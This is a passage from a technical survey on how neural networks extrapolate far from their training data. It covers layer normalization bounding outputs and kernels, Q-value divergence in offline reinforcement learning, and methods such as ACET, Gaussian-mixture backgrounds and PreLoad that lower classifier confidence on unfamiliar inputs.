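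Making the frequencies random as well removes this repetition. If a frequency has a Gaussian uncertainty with standard deviation s, averaging multiplies its wave by exp(−s²r²/2) at distance r. With s = 0.01, only about 1 percent of the wave is left at r = 300. Each sampled network still nearly repeats itself, but at different distances from the others, so the repetitions cancel in the average. Without an output bias, the averaged confidence of a two-class network then tends to 1/2.

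Meronen and colleagues' results fit this account. When they sampled all the weights of a network with 30 hidden units by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but slow, the network's uncertainty away from the data closely resembled that of the infinite network. With faster approximations, including a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation, they often estimated the uncertainty in the biases poorly and needed many more hidden units.

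## How layer normalization keeps outputs bounded

Layer normalization rescales a layer's values to a fixed overall size, separately for each input. If every path through a network includes this step, the outputs stay bounded however far the input moves from the training data, even with ReLU activations. For very wide networks trained to convergence, the bound depends only on the architecture and the training data. Bounded predictions can still be wrong, and a classifier with bounded logits can still assign one class a probability close to 1.

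### A vector of fixed length

Let z be the vector of d values entering the normalization, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Layer normalization replaces each entry by

z̃ⱼ = (zⱼ − μ)/σ.

The squares of the new entries add up to d, so z̃ has length √d for every input. (Most implementations add a small constant to σ² to avoid dividing by zero, then multiply and shift each entry by learned numbers. This changes the length but keeps it bounded.)

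For fixed weights, the rest of the network is a continuous function of z̃, and a continuous function on a sphere is bounded. If only a ReLU and an output layer with weights w and bias b follow, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖√d + |b|.

The argument fails if a residual connection carries the input around the normalization to the output, because the output then contains a term that can grow. It also fails for batch normalization, because that is a fixed affine map after training.

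Along a ray, the output also tends to a limit. Past the last kink of the layers before the first normalization, z has the form p + tq for fixed vectors p and q. Subtracting the mean leaves p′ + tq′, and dividing by σ fixes the length at √d. As t grows, z̃ tends to the vector of length √d in the direction of q′. If q′ is zero, z̃ is constant past the last kink. When the normalization directly follows the first linear layer, q is W₁v, so the limit depends only on the direction of the ray.

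Three units with the values x, 1 and −1 show the effect. After normalization, the first value is

√2·x/√(x² + 3).

The normalized value is 0.71 at x = 1, 1.22 at x = 3 and 1.39 at x = 10, and it approaches 1.41 as x grows. Normalization has turned a linear unit into an S-shaped one, similar to tanh.

### Why the bound needs training

The bound ‖w‖√d + |b| is easy to compute for a trained network, but it is not useful before training because the weights could become arbitrarily large. Large weights can even cancel the normalization.

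Suppose a network should output its input x. Feed the four values M, x, −x and −M into the normalization, where M is a large constant. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is √((M² + x²)/2), which hardly changes while x is much smaller than M. A ReLU layer can then recover x/σ from the two middle values, and multiplying by M/√2 gives

x / √(1 + x²/M²).

With M = 1,000, the output at x = 10 is 9.9995, so the network fits training data between −10 and 10 almost perfectly. At x = 1,000 the output is 707, and it approaches 1,000 as x grows. A larger M improves the fit but raises this limit, so each network is bounded but no single bound holds for every M.

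Ziomek and colleagues use this construction, for any number of inputs, to prove their Proposition 3.4, which states that no single bound holds for the outputs of all networks that minimize the training loss, even with layer normalization. A useful guarantee therefore has to account for which of these networks gradient descent finds.

### A bound from the kernel and the data

In the infinite-width limit, the average trained network is f(x) = k(x)H⁻¹y, where k(x) and H contain values of the neural tangent kernel K. Without normalization, K(x, x) grows with distance. Theorem 3.2 of Ziomek and colleagues states that a single layer normalization anywhere in a fully connected network keeps K(x, x) below a fixed constant for every input x.

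K(x, x) is the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to all the parameters. For parameters after the normalization, these derivatives depend on normalized values, which don't grow. For a weight before the normalization, the derivative stays bounded because it is the product of one factor that grows like t along a ray and another that shrinks like 1/t. The first factor is the value that the weight multiplies, which grows because the network is a ReLU network. The second is how strongly the output responds to the values entering the normalization, which shrinks because the normalization divides by σ, and σ grows like t.

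The theorem covers ReLU and leaky ReLU, and an extension covers activations that approach them for inputs of large magnitude, such as GELU and SiLU. Another extension covers a wide range of architectures, including attention, if they begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalization.

Theorem 3.3 turns the bound on the kernel into a bound on predictions. Let ψ(x) be the list of derivatives at x, so that K(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′). The learned function is then ψ(x)·F, where F = Σᵢ αᵢψ(xᵢ) and α = H⁻¹y. With n training examples and λ_min as the smallest eigenvalue of H,

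‖F‖² = αᵀHα = yᵀH⁻¹y ≤ ‖y‖²/λ_min ≤ n·(max|yᵢ|)²/λ_min.

Since ‖ψ(x)‖ is at most √C, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for every x,

|f(x)| ≤ √(Cn/λ_min)·max|yᵢ|.

The paper gives a different bound, √(C·max|yᵢ|/λ_min)·n, which cannot be right. Doubling all the labels doubles every prediction but raises this bound by only 41 percent. For example, if a network with normalization after its first layer is trained on a single example with label 100, C and λ_min are equal and the paper's bound is 10, but the network outputs 100 at the training point. The error is in the step that bounds the length of y, and it doesn't affect the conclusion that predictions stay bounded.

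Both versions apply to the average output over random initializations. A single network's output also has a random remainder, whose variance is bounded too. The paper's extended theorem applies the printed bound to the average absolute output of individual networks, but that bound omits the remainder. For example, if all the labels are zero, the bound is zero, but each network's output away from the data is nonzero.

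### The one-example network again

The two-layer network trained on the single example x = 1 with label 1 shows what normalization changes. At infinite width, normalizing the first layer has the same effect as dividing each extended input x̂ = (x, 1) by its length. The kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = 2cos θ·(π − θ) + sin θ,

where θ is the angle between x̂ and x̂′. Ziomek and colleagues prove more generally that, if a linear layer and a normalization come first, the kernel depends only on this angle. The average predictions are as follows.

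| x | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −4.50 | −0.064 |
| −10 | −0.39 | −0.055 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.02 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 45.9 | 0.65 |

The normalized network tends to 0.643 on the right and −0.064 on the left. Here C = λ_min = 2π, so the bound is 1, and the function reaches it at the training point.

With more examples the bound can be loose. Suppose the training inputs are 1 and 1.1, with labels 1 and −1. The inputs are nearly identical under the kernel, so λ_min is only 0.055 and the bound is about 15, but the function peaks at 3.6, near x = −0.2, and tends to −3.5 on the right. A bounded prediction can still lie well outside the range of the labels.

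### Curves, proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues added normalization to the finite ReLU networks they had trained on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. The normalized networks' outputs soon levelled off beyond the training data, whether the normalization came before the first hidden layer, the last one, or all of them. This made the extrapolation worse for the straight line, because an ordinary ReLU network continues the line. The researchers acknowledge that bounded extrapolation is not always correct and that continuing a trend is sometimes preferable.

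Their second test used 45,730 protein structures, each described by nine physical and chemical features. The target was a measure of how far the atoms in one structure deviate from those in another. The networks trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, which left about 1,100 larger ones for testing. The table shows R² for each method.

| Method | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
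|---|---|---|
| Normalization before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalization | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The ordinary network made more extreme predictions for large proteins, and its errors grew fastest with surface area, which fits the theory. But bounded output alone does not ensure accurate predictions. XGBoost's output is also bounded, because it adds up decision trees whose predictions are constant beyond the outermost split, yet it did worst on the larger proteins.

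The third test was to predict people's ages from photographs. The networks trained on faces from four ethnic categories and then predicted ages for people labelled "Others". Each had two hidden layers on top of a fixed image network. R² for the unfamiliar group was 0.47 with normalization before only the first hidden layer and 0.42 with normalization before both. Normalization before only the second layer performed worse than either, but better than no normalization. A theorem about growth at large distances does not directly cover ordinary photographs like these. Normalization also changes how a network trains, which may explain part of the gain.

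### Bounded logits and transformers

As in tanh networks, bounded logits keep confidence below 1 but still allow near certainty. Along a ray, confidence approaches a limit that depends on the weights, and nothing makes that limit close to 1/K. A classifier with layer normalization is therefore usually still overconfident far from the training data.

Layer-wise normalization is part of virtually every large transformer language model, according to Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. In a common design, the first layer maps the input to a vector h₀ = Ex. Each block then normalizes the current vector, processes it, and adds the result to the vector. After the last block comes a final normalization and an output matrix U. (Many models use RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean and also produces vectors of length √d.)

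The final normalization bounds the logits, whatever happens in the blocks. We can also work out their limit. Each block receives a normalized vector, so it adds only a bounded amount, while h₀ grows in proportion to t along a ray. Far enough out, the sum points in almost the same direction as Ev, and the logits tend to

U·LN(Ev),

where LN is the final normalization. The blocks contain most of the model's parameters, but they no longer affect the answer. Without the final normalization, the output would be UEx plus a bounded term, so it would again grow linearly in most directions.

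This limit matters for transformers that take numerical inputs, such as sensor readings. A language model's inputs can't grow without bound because they are tokens from a finite list. Its final normalization still allows near certainty. With 4,096 values, √d is 64, so two output weight vectors whose difference has length 0.2 can produce a logit gap of up to 12.8, which gives a two-way confidence of 0.999997.

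Some researchers are replacing or removing normalization. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) reviews several replacements, including Dynamic Tanh, which applies a scaled tanh to each value and so also keeps the vector bounded. Ziomek and colleagues suspect that Dynamic Tanh works well because wide normalized networks already have S-shaped units. But replacing the final normalization with a fixed linear map would remove the bound.

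### Estimating the value of actions nobody tried

The best-studied practical use of this bound is in reinforcement learning. An agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. The value Q(s, a) is the total future reward it can expect after that action, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ for some discount γ such as 0.99. A critic is a network that estimates Q. Q-learning trains it toward the target

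r + γ·max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded data, such as logs of a robot's past movements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the maximum is dangerous here because it can select an action that nobody took in state s′ and whose value the critic overestimates. The target then passes the error on to earlier states. An agent that could act would try the action and discover the mistake, but an offline agent can't.

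ReLU critics are prone to this error. If the critic's estimate for a given state is rising as actions reach the edge of the data, it tends to keep rising in a straight line beyond that edge, so its maximum lies at the border of the allowed actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured this on four simulated robot datasets. In one, the recorded actions had an average length of 62 percent of the maximum, while the actions the critic rated highest averaged 95 percent. In the other three, the recorded actions averaged 81 to 84 percent and the highest-rated actions averaged 98 to 99 percent.

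Actions usually have fixed limits, such as −1 to 1 for each motor, so the critic never receives actions extremely far from its training data. Its value estimates can still grow without bound because each round of training raises the targets for the next.

### An estimate that chases its own target

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, used the neural tangent kernel to work out when this happens. Take one recorded state and action, x, and let x* be the next state together with its highest-rated action. The critic's error is

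δ = r + γQ(x*) − Q(x).

Training moves Q(x) at the rate δK(x, x), but it also moves Q(x*) at the rate δK(x*, x). As long as x* stays the same, δ therefore changes at the rate

(γK(x*, x) − K(x, x))·δ.

If γK(x*, x) is larger than K(x, x), the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it, and the error grows. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation.

The one-example network's prediction at any point x* is exactly the ratio K(x*, x)/K(x, x) for x = 1. Without normalization, this ratio is 1.43 at x* = 2 and 5.02 at x* = 10, so the error grows with γ = 0.99. With normalization after the first layer, the ratio never exceeds 1 and the error shrinks. Yue and colleagues found the same contrast in a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units. Without normalization, a small change to the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much. With normalization,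 the effect was largest at (0.1, 0.2) and faded with distance.

For a whole dataset, let X contain the recorded inputs and X* the corresponding next inputs. The errors grow if the matrix γK(X*, X) − K(X, X) has an eigenvalue with positive real part. This assumes that the highest-rated actions and the kernel, up to its overall scale, have stopped changing. Yue and colleagues observed this stabilization in their experiments but could not fully explain it.

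The theory's predictions were accurate. For a two-layer critic trained by plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that the reciprocal of the estimates falls linearly and reaches zero at a definite step. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 of one run reached zero at step 605, and the run broke down there. With Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, a three-layer critic's estimates grew with the cube of the number of steps, as predicted.

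Even with normalization, growth is still possible for some datasets. Two recorded inputs may be almost identical under the kernel while their next inputs are very different. The matrix can then have a positive eigenvalue even if K(x, x) is the same for every x.

### Critics with layer normalization

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, gave a simpler argument for normalizing the critic of an agent that learns half from recorded data and half from its own new experience. They note that normalization in the last hidden layer bounds the critic's estimates by ‖w‖, the length of the output weights, without stopping the agent from trying new actions. For standard layer normalization the bound should be ‖w‖√d, where d is the number of units in the layer, which is 16 times larger with 256 units. The bound also holds only for fixed weights,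 and the weights grow in a diverging critic, so the bound alone cannot explain why training stays stable, which the kernel argument addresses.

Ball and colleagues trained networks on points within a circle of radius 0.5, labelled with their distance from the center. Outside the circle, the ordinary network's output kept growing and the normalized network's did not. The true distance also grows linearly along every ray from the center, so the ordinary network's growth was the right kind of extrapolation. The example therefore shows that normalization limits growth, not that it improves accuracy. Limiting growth helps a critic because taking the maximum selects high estimates, which makes an overestimate more harmful than an underestimate.

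The robot experiments are stronger evidence. An agent had to spin a pen, open a door and move a ball with a simulated hand, given only 22 human demonstrations. It made no progress on any task without layer normalization, but with it the agent did better than earlier methods had with the full data.

Yue and colleagues tested normalization in purely offline learning. The table shows scores for one task, where 100 is roughly expert level. CQL lowers the estimates for unrecorded actions, while TD3+BC and Diffusion-QL keep the agent close to the recorded actions.

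| Method and data | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, 1% of the data, total over nine walking and running tasks | 50 | 300 |
| TD3+BC, same data and tasks | 70 | 228 |
| Diffusion-QL, average over six maze tasks | 29.6 | 80.8 |

With all the data, normalization barely changed the results on the walking and running tasks. In the mazes, much of the gain came from stability late in training. If we count only the best score from each run, Diffusion-QL reached 75.4 without normalization and 87.4 with it.

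In one maze task, keeping the policy close to recorded actions did not fully replace layer normalization. With a weak constraint, Diffusion-QL improved at first, then diverged, and its score fell to zero. With a strong constraint, it copied the poor recorded behaviour and never got out of the maze. With layer normalization and the weak constraint, it performed well throughout.

In Yue and colleagues' comparison, weight decay and dropout did not stop the divergence, and batch normalization made the estimates swing widely. Batch normalization computes its statistics over many inputs. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that using the statistics of recorded actions to evaluate the agent's own actions can hide the difference between them and seriously harm learning. Layer normalization avoids this problem because it computes its statistics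 from each input separately.

*Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that TD3+BC learned faster and more stably on two tasks with a normalized critic, and improved further when the network that chooses the actions was normalized too. *WOMBET* (2026) uses an ensemble of normalized critics and takes their lowest estimate. Taking the minimum helps where the critics disagree, but ReLU networks trained on the same data often continue the same trend beyond that data.

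### Bounded estimates can still rise

Normalization limits how high the estimates go but does not make them decrease outside the data. The normalized unit √2·x/√(x² + 3) increases everywhere, so its maximum over any interval is still at the right-hand end. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* reports measurements consistent with this. In one of four datasets, normalization reduced the length of the highest-rated actions only from 95 to 94 percent of the maximum, and in the other three it made no difference.

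The paper's method, PARS, makes two changes to a normalized critic, one of which is to multiply all rewards by a large constant. This forces the network to distinguish more finely between similar inputs. In a small regression test, raising the constant from 1 to 100 reduced the kernel's similarity between a point at the edge of the data and points outside it. As a result, training on recorded actions raises the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions less.

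PARS also trains the critic to give the lowest possible value to impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed limits. Placing them closer hurt performance, probably because the penalty then affected estimates for allowed actions. The theory of the far field suggests that such distant points work well with normalization because a normalized critic tends to a constant along each ray. The penalty can set that constant to a low value, so the estimate has to fall somewhere between the data and the distant points. An ordinary ReLU critic can match a constant there only if its slope is zero.

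On eight maze tasks, PARS averaged 81.6, compared with 60.6 for the best of ten earlier general methods. Most of the gain came from the larger mazes. On the two tasks in the largest maze, PARS scored 66.4 and 51.4, while the best general methods scored 22.4 and 14.2. A method designed for reaching goals scored 54.6 on the second task, slightly more than PARS. On walking and running tasks, where earlier methods already worked well, the average rose only from 76.3 to 77.3.

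## Training and design that keep confidence low far away

Training on noise images can bring a ReLU classifier's confidence on such images down to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, but its confidence still tends to 1 along almost every ray. Guaranteeing low confidence far from the data requires changing how the classifier computes its probabilities. It can mix in the uniform distribution as the input moves away from the data, or add a class for unfamiliar inputs, with a score that grows faster than all the others. These changes take little computation, but they don't guarantee much about unfamiliar inputs close to the data.

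### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues add a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

average of −log p_y(x) over the training examples + λ · average of log maxₖ pₖ(z) over noise images z.

The second term is the log of the confidence on noise. Its minimum is −log K, which it reaches when all K classes get the same probability. Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half have random pixel values. The researchers then blur all of them and stretch their contrast to the full range. With λ = 1, half of each training batch is noise.

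This plain version is called CEDA, for confidence enhancing data augmentation. It lowers confidence on the noise images it draws, but not necessarily on other images nearby. The worst-case version, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), therefore replaces the second term by

λ · average of max over u of log maxₖ pₖ(u), where each pixel of u is within 0.3 of the same pixel of z.

For each noise image, the method uses 40 steps of gradient ascent to search for the nearby image on which the network is most confident, then trains the network on that image. The table shows the mean confidence of three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. A uniform prediction has confidence 0.1. For the adversarial noise, the researchers used 200 steps.

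| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA lowers confidence only on the noise images, since a search nearby still finds images that the network classifies with almost full confidence. ACET lowers confidence on those nearby images too. On MNIST, however, CEDA was enough, with a mean confidence of 0.102 on adversarial noise compared with 0.162 for ACET.

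Neither method made a noticeable difference on CIFAR-100 images, which are photographs of other objects in the same style as the training images. Noise training can lower confidence on images that look very different from the training set, such as house numbers, but it does little to lower confidence on a photograph of an unfamiliar animal.

The test error on CIFAR-10 was 8.87 percent with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44 percent with ACET. On the other three datasets, CEDA and ACET changed the test error by less than one percentage point.

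### Why noise training does not repeal the theorem

CEDA and ACET change the weights of a ReLU network, but the confidence theorem still holds as long as the classes have different slopes. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment on uniform noise with ACET. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9 percent confidence on MNIST rose from 1.5 without ACET to 3.0 × 10¹⁵ with it. It rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN, and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

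The MNIST network's classes have almost equal slopes in these directions, which comes very close to violating the theorem's premise. The winning logit needs to gain only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the others per unit of the scaling factor to lead by 9 at a factor of 3 × 10¹⁵. But uniform noise images all point in similar directions, so this test does not show whether the slopes are also nearly equal in other directions.

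ACET did better on valid images. When the scaled images were clipped back to the range from 0 to 1, its confidence exceeded 95 percent on none of the MNIST or CIFAR-100 images and on 3.4 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, but still on 50.2 percent of the SVHN images. At a scaling factor of 49.8, about 98 percent of the pixel values are at their maximum, so these images are almost entirely white and unlike the noise used in training.

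Training on photographs instead of noise does not remove the problem either. Outlier exposure, a method much like CEDA, trains the network to give every class equal confidence on a large collection of unrelated images. Rashid and colleagues applied their threshold test to CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way, and every noise image multiplied by 10,000 still passed as familiar.

### Mixing in a background density

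Hein and colleagues considered modelling the density of the data but thought it less promising, because powerful generative models can assign high density to unfamiliar inputs. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) avoids this problem by using mixtures of Gaussians, whose behaviour far from the training data is easy to control.

Their model assumes that an input comes either from the data or from a background of unrelated inputs, for which every class is equally likely. Let sₖ(x) be the ReLU network's softmax probability for class k, and let r(x) be the density of the data at x divided by the density of the background. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

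p(k|x) = (r·sₖ(x) + 1/K) / (r + 1).

For large r this is almost the network's own probability, and for small r it is almost 1/K. The ranking of the classes never changes. Since sₖ(x) is at most 1, every class satisfies

p(k|x) ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K)·r/(r + 1),

so it is enough to prove that r tends to 0, however confident the network becomes.

Each density is a sum of Gaussians. Let σ be the largest width in the data mixture, A the sum of its coefficients, and D the distance from x to its nearest center. The data density is then at most A·exp(−D²/(2σ²)). The background density is at least as large as any one of its components. Pick one with width θ and coefficient β, and let c be the largest distance from its center to any center in the data mixture. By the triangle inequality, x is at most D + c away from it, which gives

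r ≤ (A/β)·exp(−D²/(2σ²) + (D + c)²/(2θ²)).

If θ is larger than σ, the negative term dominates as D grows, and r tends to 0 faster than exponentially. If one of the data Gaussians were wider than all the background ones, r would instead tend to infinity and the network's overconfidence would return. So after every training step, Meinke and Hein make each background width at least twice the largest data width.

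In a two-dimensional example with ten classes, the two mixtures are single Gaussians at the origin, with widths 1 and 2 respectively, and the network is assumed to be completely certain everywhere. Then r = 4·exp(−3D²/8), and the combined confidence is as follows.

| Distance from the center | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 82% | 76% | 52% | 21% | 10.9% | 10.03% |

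Meinke and Hein's Theorem 3.1 also gives an explicit distance beyond which confidence is at most (1 + ε)/K. The printed formula is missing a factor of √2 in the term that contains ε. With a training point at the origin and ε = 0.01, the printed formula gives a distance of 3.3 for this example, but the confidence there is still 15.6 percent. The correct distance is 4.7. The error does not affect the limit of 1/K.

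### What the densities do near the data

With many dimensions, confidence changes abruptly from the network's own value to the uniform value. In the same example with 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, points drawn from the data Gaussian lie about 28 units from the center. Confidence falls from 99.9 percent at a distance of 37.8 to 10.1 percent at 38.3. An unfamiliar input at distance 30 therefore gets the network's own confidence almost unchanged.

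In their experiments, Meinke and Hein used 100 Gaussians for each mixture and took the background from a large collection of small photographs, on which they also trained the network to be uncertain. The probability that a CIFAR-10 test image received higher confidence than a CIFAR-100 image was 87.3 percent for an ordinary network and 94.2 percent for theirs. Outlier exposure, which uses the photographs but no densities, reached 95.3 percent, so the improvement close to the data comes from the photographs.

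The densities guarantee low confidence throughout neighbourhoods of points far from the data. Moving x by at most R shortens its distance to each data center by at most R and lengthens its distance to each background center by at most R, which gives an upper limit on r. Meinke and Hein took 200 uniform noise images per dataset and computed the largest ball around each in which confidence provably stays below 1.1/K. They then searched these balls for images on which other classifiers were more confident than on a typical test image, and the search always succeeded for ordinary networks.

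When ACET's training started from photographs, this search succeeded in at most 3.5 percent of the balls on any dataset. When the training started from uniform noise, the search succeeded in 64.5 percent of the balls on CIFAR-10 and in more than 95 percent on SVHN and CIFAR-100. Worst-case training protects only against the changes it searches, and Meinke and Hein explain that their balls, which use a distance adapted to the data, overlap little with the neighbourhoods of ±0.3 per pixel used in ACET's training.

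The densities can also lower confidence on real data. On 5.3 percent of CIFAR-10 test images, the combined confidence was below 11 percent.

### A second network instead of densities

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free*, keep the uniform background but use a small second network to estimate the probability q(x) that an input comes from the data. The class probabilities are then

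p(k|x) = q(x)·sₖ(x) + (1 − q(x))/K.

The second network outputs a score g(x), and q(x) is the sigmoid of that score. Its last layer has only negative weights, so

g(x) = b − Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ(x), with every aⱼ > 0,

where the hⱼ are the values of the last hidden ReLU units. Along a ray, each hⱼ eventually becomes affine. It can never be negative, so its final slope is zero or positive. If at least one slope is positive, g tends to minus infinity, q tends to 0 and every class probability tends to 1/K. The same ray lemma that leads to overconfidence in an ordinary classifier here leads to uncertainty. (The last hidden layer has to use ordinary ReLU, because leaky ReLU values can decrease without limit.)

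The proof fails only in directions where every hⱼ stays constant. Meinke and colleagues found no such direction in their tests. Unlike the density method, this one gives no explicit distance.

In return, it offers guarantees for unfamiliar images near the data. Under the probability formula, confidence is at most q + (1 − q)/K, so an upper limit on q also limits confidence. To find this limit, the researchers calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can take when every pixel changes by up to 0.01. They train the second network to keep the limit low on unrelated photographs.

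These guarantees are still weak, and Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that they are not yet useful in practice against adversaries. Their CIFAR-100 classifier gave a test image higher confidence than an image of a house number 93.7 percent of the time. If an adversary can change each pixel of the house number by up to 0.01, this figure is guaranteed to be at least 33.9 percent. For an ordinary network the guaranteed minimum was zero, and actual attacks reduced the figure to 0.2 percent.

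### An extra class that outgrows the others

A simpler idea is to add a class for unfamiliar inputs and train it on unrelated images. If the network computes this class's logit in the usual way, any of the K + 1 logits could have the largest slope, and nothing ensures that the extra class's logit will be the largest far from the data. Rashid and colleagues tested this method on noise multiplied by 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the network classified an average of 20 percent of the noise images as familiar over five runs, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is consistent with accepting all of them in one run and none in the other four. On MNIST, it detected all the scaled noise but missed 99.9 percent of the inputs equally far away in random directions.

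Rashid and colleagues' method, PreLoad, makes the extra logit grow faster than the others. Let G(x) be the vector of values in the last hidden layer. The ordinary logits are w_c·G(x) + b_c, and the extra one is

z(x) = Σⱼ uⱼGⱼ(x)² + b, with every uⱼ > 0.

With u as the smallest of the uⱼ, the extra logit is at least u‖G‖² + b, whereas an ordinary logit is at most ‖w_c‖‖G‖ + b_c. The lead of the extra class is therefore at least

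u‖G‖² − ‖w_c‖‖G‖ + b − b_c,

which tends to infinity whenever ‖G‖ does. Theorem 6 of the paper states that the extra class then wins along the ray from the origin through almost every input, and its proof shows that the extra class's probability tends to 1.

As printed, the theorem requires the entries of Vx, the rates at which the hidden values grow, to all be different. Most layers that end in ReLU violate this condition, because two hidden units that are both off have the same rate, zero. But the proof only requires one of the values to grow. If layer normalization keeps G bounded, none of them grows, and the extra class is not guaranteed to score highest.

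Far from the training data, the probabilities of the original classes go to 0 instead of 1/K, and the probability of the extra class for unfamiliar inputs goes to 1. The proportions between the original classes do not change, so dropping the extra class and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 brings back the old overconfidence.

The theorem does not give the distance at which the extra class takes over. Suppose there is a single growing value h, the two original classes have logits h and 0, and the extra class has logit 0.1h² − 5. At h = 10, the first class still has a probability of 99.3 percent. The extra class overtakes it at h = 13.7, and at h = 20 the first class has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the coefficient is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the extra class overtakes the first only at about h = 1,005.

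In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, PreLoad detected every distant input on all five datasets, for both scaled noise and random directions. The next table shows how often unfamiliar but valid images passed a threshold that accepts 95 percent of genuine test images, averaged over six image sets (lower is better).

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.9% | 23.7% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
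| Outlier exposure | 5.5% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Extra class, ordinary logit | 3.3% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 6.6% | 1.1% | 6.0% | 25.9% |
| PreLoad, added by fine-tuning | 8.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% | 39.5% |

An extra class with an ordinary logit does about as well here, so squaring the hidden values makes little difference. As with the densities, most of the improvement near the data comes from the training images. Some unfamiliar images remain as hard as before. When the CIFAR-100 classifiers were given CIFAR-10 images, 79.2 percent passed with the ordinary network, 80.5 percent with PreLoad and 88.9 percent with the fine-tuned version.

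### Costs and guarantees compared

The methods differ clearly in accuracy on CIFAR-100, the hardest of these classification tasks. The last column gives the increase in test error, in percentage points, over the ordinary network in the same study.

| Method | Along almost every ray | Guarantee near the data | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDA | Certainty | None | 0.8 |
| ACET | Certainty | None | 0.3 |
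| Meinke and Hein | 1/K, with an explicit distance | None | 2.6 |
| Meinke and colleagues | 1/K | Weak, for changes of 0.01 per pixel | 0.6 |
| PreLoad | Certainty of the extra class | None | 5.4 |
| PreLoad, fine-tuned | Certainty of the extra class | None | 0.5 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminates PreLoad's loss of accuracy, but the fine-tuned version detects fewer unfamiliar images. ACET takes the most computation to train, because each noise image needs 40 gradient steps before the network trains on it. The other methods add little computation to each prediction. Meinke and Hein's method adds distances to 200 centers, Meinke and colleagues' adds an 11-megabyte network, and PreLoad adds one output. None of them averages over random weights, unlike the Bayesian construction with cubic variance growth, which does so to bring confidence down to 1/K.

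### Distance between hidden features

Many later methods measure distance in a hidden layer rather than between the inputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning (2026)* reviews several that need only one pass through one network. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), for example, fits a Gaussian mixture to the hidden values and treats low density as a sign of an unfamiliar input. According to the review, such methods are attractive when predictions must be fast, but their reliability depends on the architecture and the details of training.

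One reason to change training is feature collapse, in which different inputs produce the same hidden values. No density fitted to those values can tell the inputs apart. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input, as the standard precaution against it during training.

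In Rashid and colleagues' tests, DDU caught all the distant inputs but missed 38 percent of the unfamiliar valid images on CIFAR-10 and 66 percent on CIFAR-100. The researchers apparently fitted the mixture to a network without spectral normalization, so the results may understate DDU's performance. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) also measures distance in a hidden layer without retraining the network, and reports that discarding predictions in low-density regions makes the remaining ones more accurate.

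### Newer losses, noise classes and error bounds

Other recent work changes the training but not how the network behaves far from the data. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) replaces the usual loss. With the new loss, the probability that a CIFAR-10 image had lower predictive entropy than a house-number image rose from 88.4 to 94.9 percent. For CIFAR-100 images, it rose only from 86.2 to 87.2 percent. The paper calls the house numbers "Far-OOD", but they are valid images, so their distance from the training data is bounded. The confidence theorem still applies to a ReLU network trained with this loss.

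*ContraMap* (2026) uses an extra class trained on noise to mark uncertain places in a robot's map. If noise and data are equally common, the noise has constant density n, and the data density g(d) falls with the distance d from the data, then the ideal probability of the noise class is

n / (n + g(d)),

which rises with distance. This describes the best possible classifier in the region that the noise covers. A map has limits, so noise can cover all of it. In an unbounded space, a ReLU network with an ordinary extra logit could still become certain of a different class beyond the noise.

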